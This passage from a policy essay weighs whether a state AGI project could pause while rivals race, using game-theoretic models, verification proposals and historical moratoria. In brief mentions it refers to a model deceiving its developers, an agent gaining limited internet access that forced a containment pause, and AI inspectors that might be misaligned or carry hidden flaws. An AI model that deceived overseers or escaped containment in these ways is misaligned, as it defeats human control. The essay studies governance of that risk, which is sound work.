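MacAskill tentatively thinks his plan is feasible and desirable. He thinks American leaders would accept much larger sacrifices if they expected AI to start improving itself explosively, but that they probably won't expect this. He calls many of the demands allies might make "far outside the current realm of likelihood". He has also become less sure the project is a good idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, and Brundage is not sure his own version is the right plan.

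European proposals are more confident, perhaps because they require less of Washington. CFG sees growing political will for the institution it proposes, which would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years and would not initially include the United States. A commentator in Science|Business, however, considers the European Commission's initiatives far short of what Europe needs (*The European Commission is playing with words*). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle-sized powers could feasibly build frontier models together, although the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and the European Union only 5 percent.

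Such a partnership would not give its members a veto over an American project, but it might give them bargaining power. MacAskill lists the threat of a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", among the ways to bring the United States into a joint one. The partnership could also add another competitor. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that the politically realistic project, a new laboratory that tries to catch up, would do little for safety, and that a pause combined with a merger of all the companies would help but is probably unrealistic. Bostrom considers his own model of widely held private companies more practical than one based on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is near.

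An American project could still adopt the split key without a new international organisation. Congress could require the project to lock any halted model and give some pieces of the key to two or three allies. The president could order the project to train another model, but could not use the old one without those governments' help unless someone had kept an unlocked copy.

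## Could a state project stop at a gate while a rival keeps going?

Allies who hold part of a key can keep a halted model locked, but they cannot make a government want to halt while a rival is still training. Leaders who expect to lose their lead during a pause have a strong reason to override the board or move the work elsewhere. Leaders who do want to stop still have to convince others that they will. A rival that doubts a promise to stop will probably keep racing, and staff who doubt it may not bother to raise the alarm.

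### When a pause is worth the risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project's leaders score a catastrophe as 0 and safe AGI under their own control as 1. If they proceed at once, they have an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If they pause for more safety work and are still ahead afterwards, their chance of success is 95 percent. If the rival builds AGI first, the expected score is 0.21, assuming a 70 percent chance that the rival keeps control of its AI and a score of 0.3 if it does.

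If *p* is the chance that the lead outlasts the pause, pausing is worth 0.95*p* + 0.21(1 − *p*), while proceeding is worth 0.80. The two are equal when *p* is 0.59 ÷ 0.74, or about 80 percent. Leaders who were only 70 percent sure of keeping their lead would proceed and accept a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

If proceeding at once succeeds only half the time, a 39 percent chance of keeping the lead is enough to justify the pause. The table shows how this minimum changes with the leaders' view of a rival's victory.

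| Value of the rival arriving first | Minimum *p* if proceeding succeeds 80% of the time | Minimum *p* if proceeding succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 84% | 53% |
| 0.21 | 80% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 67% | Any chance above zero |

In this example, evidence that the model is dangerous does more to justify a pause than a modest improvement in relations with the rival. If a risk monitoring team lowered its estimate of success from 80 to 50 percent, leaders would need only half as much confidence in their lead to justify pausing.

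A leader that pauses may also stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind when the leader stops. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's methods and has less to learn from them as the gap closes. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. On those figures, the leader would still be ahead after a 90-day pause in either case, but not after a two-year pause. The inputs describe a scenario and are not measurements, but they suggest that good security gives the leader more time for safety work, since a rival that cannot copy its methods takes longer to catch up.

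The timing of a pause matters too. Gan tested two domestic rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before developers may use new models for research. Both made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raised the total risk of one worldwide. They slowed the leader mostly near the end, when the follower could catch up with highly capable AI of its own. A board that approved a project at its early gates and stopped it at the last one could have the same effect.

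### How competition erodes caution

The example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but each side's caution depends on the other's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.

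A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus the "enmity" to each of the others. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. With a maximum capability of 1.5, two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 percent. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases with the same maximum capability.

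| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely here. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak drops precautions to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind drops them to stay ahead.

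The model gives some support to merging companies into one state project. Suppose a merger cut the number of teams from five to two but alarmed a foreign government, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1. The chance of disaster would still fall in all three columns, though only from 54 to 52 percent if every team knew every team's capability.

That is a weak basis for policy, because the model leaves out most of what a safety board would do. In the model, teams choose once and cannot pause, watch a rival or sign an agreement, and a team that is even slightly ahead always wins.

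In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race in which luck affects who wins. A state's chance of winning rises with its lead at a rate called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning. At 20, the same lead gives it 88 percent. Under most conditions, more decisive races are more dangerous. Making capabilities public lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive. Officials who believe that a few weeks' lead in AGI would bring lasting dominance think they are in a highly decisive race, so openness might frighten them into taking more risks.

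A state that has fallen behind may still act cautiously. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can wait until they understand a technology better. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead. A safety improvement can also backfire by leading a state to deploy something riskier than it otherwise would have.

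*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were losing were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Volunteers in a simplified game may behave differently from heads of government, but the result fits the theory. It also suggests that a project should be most careful about its own decisions just after bad news about a rival.

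Rivals may restrain themselves without a treaty if they are frightened enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels either racing or mutual restraint can last, and when the danger is high only restraint can. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, a classified project would weaken one of the main reasons for either side to hold back.

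### When officials exaggerate the rival

In the earlier case where proceeding succeeds 80 percent of the time, suppose the true chance that the lead outlasts the pause is 85 percent, but officials overstate the rival's progress and tell the president it is 60 percent. Pausing is worth 0.84, compared with 0.80 for proceeding, but the false estimate makes it seem worth only 0.65, so the president proceeds. The chance of a catastrophe, whether American or foreign, is then 20 percent instead of the roughly 9 percent it would have been with a pause.

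The same exaggeration would not matter if proceeding succeeded only half the time, because even 60 percent is well above the 39 percent needed. Threat inflation does the most harm when the danger is serious but not overwhelming, which may be how a divided board sees a new model.

Fear of Germany drove much of the work on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Hastings-Woodhouse gives a recent example of alarm about China. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that anyone extending existing trends could have predicted the model's performance.

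Her remedy is the separate intelligence office described earlier. She compares it to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which made long-range projections of military and technological trends. The office could estimate how much electricity Chinese data centres use, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers.

Separating the intelligence office from the builders removes the builders' motive to exaggerate the threat from a rival, but intelligence officers have their own motive, because people usually blame an agency more for missing a threat than for overstating one. The office should therefore make forecasts that can be checked within months, such as when a Chinese model will reach a given test score, and the congressional committees should see how accurate those forecasts were. A president who overrode the board because of a rival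 could also be required to state in the order how long the proposed pause would last and how likely the lead over that rival was to outlast it. Congress could then compare those figures with the office's estimates.

### Making a promise to stop believable

A commitment is credible if others expect whoever made it to keep it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined how the United States could make credible commitments about powerful AI. They focused on a promise not to use an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival, but much of their reasoning applies to a promise to pause.

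A government can show good faith by spending resources now, as countries do when they mobilise troops in a crisis. It can also arrange to be penalised if it later breaks its promise, which researchers call "tying hands". A public promise does this if voters or allies would punish a leader who broke it.

Suppose two countries agree to pause. Each gains 10 points if both keep the agreement, but a country that trains in secret while the other stops gains 30. Giving up 5 points at the start does little to show that a country will keep the agreement, because a country planning to cheat has even more reason to do it than an honest one. A penalty can work better. If a cheating country is caught with probability *q* and then loses 40 points, cheating is worth 30 − 40*q* on average. That is less than 10 only if *q* is above 50 percent, so this penalty deters cheating only if detection is more likely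 than not.

Some sacrifices made in advance do separate honest countries from cheats, because they take away the means of cheating. A country that puts its most advanced chips under foreign inspection gives up little if it intends to stop, but a great deal if it planned a secret training run.

Patell and Guest also argue that a penalty that deters a government today may look trivial once powerful AI has made the country far richer and stronger. They add that intentions can change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders change their minds. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country. These problems favour agreements that start early, when a country would gain less from a breach, and that rely more on inspectors or hardware than on reputation.

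Staff also need reasons to believe the promise. A researcher who expects managers to restart a run within the hour has little reason to risk a career by stopping it, and one who has heard that OpenAI did not deliver the 20 percent of compute it promised may discount any pledge. The project could give up some training time in advance by halting a real run for a few days, on a date the board chose, so that everyone saw the procedure work. It could also ensure that no bonus depended on a launch date. The funding restrictions described earlier would penalise an unauthorised restart.

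### Telling China

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the intelligence office to plan for a long American pause before one is needed, in as much detail as the United States once planned for nuclear war. The government would tell China that it had stopped, seek a treaty and, ideally, provide verifiable evidence of the capabilities that had caused the alarm.

Officials would have to choose carefully what evidence to show. Proof that a model could break into well-defended networks might make China want a similar model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects to voluntary moratoriums partly because militaries want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger a halt. Evidence that a model had deceived its own developers would be less tempting, because no government wants a weapon it cannot control. But the details might still help a rival build a similar model, so officials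 would need to agree in advance on what they could show.

Officials would also have to decide when to tell the rival about a halt. A halt of a few days to repair a network fault would not justify a call to Beijing. If the halt was likely to last for months, telling the rival early would give it more time to stop as well, but would also reveal that the leader had paused. A sensible plan would set a deadline for the decision, so that officials did not put it off until the lead was gone.

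China would be more likely to believe the message if the two governments were already exchanging information. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that they share the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on the capabilities of their internal models. Such exchanges would help each side judge whether the other was approaching dangerous AI, and could lead to formal verification.

The leader could also offer something in return for restraint. In Stafford and Trager (2022), *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In some conditions the pact needs no outside enforcement, because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. An American project might offer medical or energy research,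 but it would have to do so while China still had reason to prefer the deal to catching up.

### Checking that a halt is real

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that no physical trace distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. The same chips can serve customers during the day and train a new model at night.

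In 2025 the most practical verification methods were indirect. Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres, and inspectors can count the chips inside them. To control what the chips do, engineers would need to build the rules into the hardware. Under a design called offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it has a current licence. Another design, called fixed set, limits the network connections between chips so that nobody can combine them into a large cluster. A RAND study concluded that such mechanisms were possible in principle but might take several years to develop and deploy. Supporters of a more flexible version thought that about 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing prototypes.

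Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors. An AI could examine a project's code on the premises and report only whether the project was complying, whereas a human inspector might pass secrets to their own government. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspecting AI, which could be misaligned or contain a hidden flaw.

Proposals in 2026 described complete regimes, but the tools to implement them were still unfinished. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan analysed, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited clusters. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies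 published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. By late September more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

Even a well-monitored pause becomes harder to maintain as it goes on. Both countries keep acquiring chips, so a country that cheated could reach the frozen frontier faster in the second year than in the first. In Gan's example, the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The other side then has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Both countries would gain from the agreement for about 19 months. Verified safety research by both would extend that period to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to nearly 32.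 Doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out the agreement from the start.

All these periods are much shorter than Plan A's five-year pause. The figures depend on guesses about what each government values, but they support Hastings-Woodhouse's case for starting a verification programme when the project starts instead of waiting for a crisis. A treaty that also limited the growth of computing power would lengthen these periods. Rivals have cooperated on verification before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking a limit on the size of nuclear tests, while both were still building weapons.

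### The threat of sabotage

A government that cannot persuade a rival to stop may try to force it to. In the sabotage standoff described earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to escalate from spying to hidden attacks that spoil training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally to missiles. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies or hackers could still get in.

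This threat could make it easier for the leader to pause. In the earlier example, a 70 percent chance of keeping the lead was too low to justify a pause. If sabotage could stop the rival in half of the cases where it would otherwise get ahead, the chance would rise to 85 percent and the pause would be worthwhile. That calculation leaves out the possibility that sabotage starts a war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* objects that each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see its progress and interfere. The authors find it unclear whether such a standoff would be stable, and it might fail if training came to need fewer chips. Large training runs also often go wrong for innocent reasons, so a government might wrongly suspect sabotage. It might also mistakenly attack a data centre that was doing only safety research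 during an honest pause.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to accept inspections and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They think a treaty would fail without the threat of force because each side would suspect the other of secret work. The threat of force seems more useful for backing up an agreement than for replacing one, since inspectors can settle many doubts that would otherwise lead to an attack.

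### Pauses that governments and companies have made

NASA stopped flying astronauts for about 20 months in the middle of the race to the Moon. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a test on the launch pad killed the three-man crew of Apollo 1. The next crew did not fly until 11 October 1968. Engineers used the time to design a hatch that opened quickly, remove flammable materials and stop filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad. NASA suspended the most dangerous activity but kept learning by launching three Apollo missions without crews.

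NASA still met President Kennedy's deadline, landing on the Moon in July 1969, but it had some luck because the Soviet program also paused. Vladimir Komarov died on the first crewed Soyuz flight in April 1967, and the Soviet Union flew no more crews until October 1968. NASA also had an obvious reason to stop and knew roughly what to repair. An AGI project might have to pause over an ambiguous test result, without a known fix, while a rival keeps working.

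The nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years without inspections. The United States and Britain suspended their tests at the end of October 1958, as talks on a ban began in Geneva, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. All three had tested heavily that year, so stopping set them back less at first than it would have a year earlier. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

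The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961 with the first of dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. Monitoring stations could detect large explosions but not preparations for them. An AI project could prepare a training run just as secretly, and the run itself might be harder to detect than a nuclear test.

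It was also hard to decide what counted as a test. During the moratorium, Los Alamos secretly conducted experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, partly to check that an accident could not set off a warhead. American officials did not regard these as weapons tests. A pause on AI would raise the same question about safety research that needed a powerful model. The moratorium did help prepare for a lasting agreement. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

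OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much shorter, at about 25 days in total. On 18 August, while still assessing Astra, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after the agent described earlier gained limited internet access.

A developer in a fierce commercial race can therefore stop briefly to repair its containment. That decision was easier than the one a state project might face, because few leads disappear in 11 days and engineers could identify much of what they had to fix. Stopping for a year because nobody could show that a model was aligned would put far more of a project's lead at risk.

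### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies have become more cautious about promising such a stop. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Anthropic accepted that an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy implied a commitment to pause if capabilities outran its ability to show that a model was safe. Later versions contained the exception described earlier, for when a less careful developer was getting ahead. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

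In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. Under its new policy, Anthropic promised a delay if it was leading the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Its later promise of a 14-day wait is narrower but much easier to check, because anyone who knows when training ended can count the days.

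Conditional promises are more honest than promises a company would break under pressure. But each company judges for itself whether it is in the lead and whether others are being careless. If two developers both make such promises, each can cite the other as a reason to continue. A state project could cite China in the same way, so its charter should not let the programme director decide whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards.

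Stopping alone also achieves less than a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the model from the study of safety compute to three competing companies. In the model, a common limit on the share of computing power used for capabilities lengthens the race from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 4 percent. When only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partially.

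The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). As Gan points out, it does not limit how fast they develop AI. A single state project could limit the speed of all American work, but it would still need China's agreement to get the full benefit.

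### Would any slowdown hand the race to China?

Amodei's call for a slower pace in September won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. Others object that a rival will keep going if the leader slows down. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a "hands-off" position whose supporters oppose even compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, arguing that these would let China win. One reason they give is that the same supporters would also sell advanced chips to adversaries and release the strongest American models openly.

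The objection is strong when the lead is short and the proposed pause is long. If China were two months behind and had as much computing power as the United States, a one-year US pause would probably give China the lead. China might also use the time to train models in secret while its diplomats discussed a treaty. A board that ignored those possibilities would make a serious mistake.

But the word "any" is too strong, since an 11-day pause would not lose a six-month lead. Even if pausing were certain to lose the race, proceeding would be the better choice in the earlier example only if it had more than a 21 percent chance of success. Harris and Harris collected estimates of the chance of losing control that ran as high as 80 percent. At that level, letting the rival arrive first would be slightly better, provided the rival had a better chance of keeping control.

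Officials may not reason this way. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that leaders in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton considered any risk of igniting the atmosphere above three in a million too high. A president who valued a Chinese victory at 0 would need to be 84 percent sure of keeping the lead before pausing a model with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. The same president would need no assurance about China to approve safety work that runs alongside training, or a pause too short for China to catch up.
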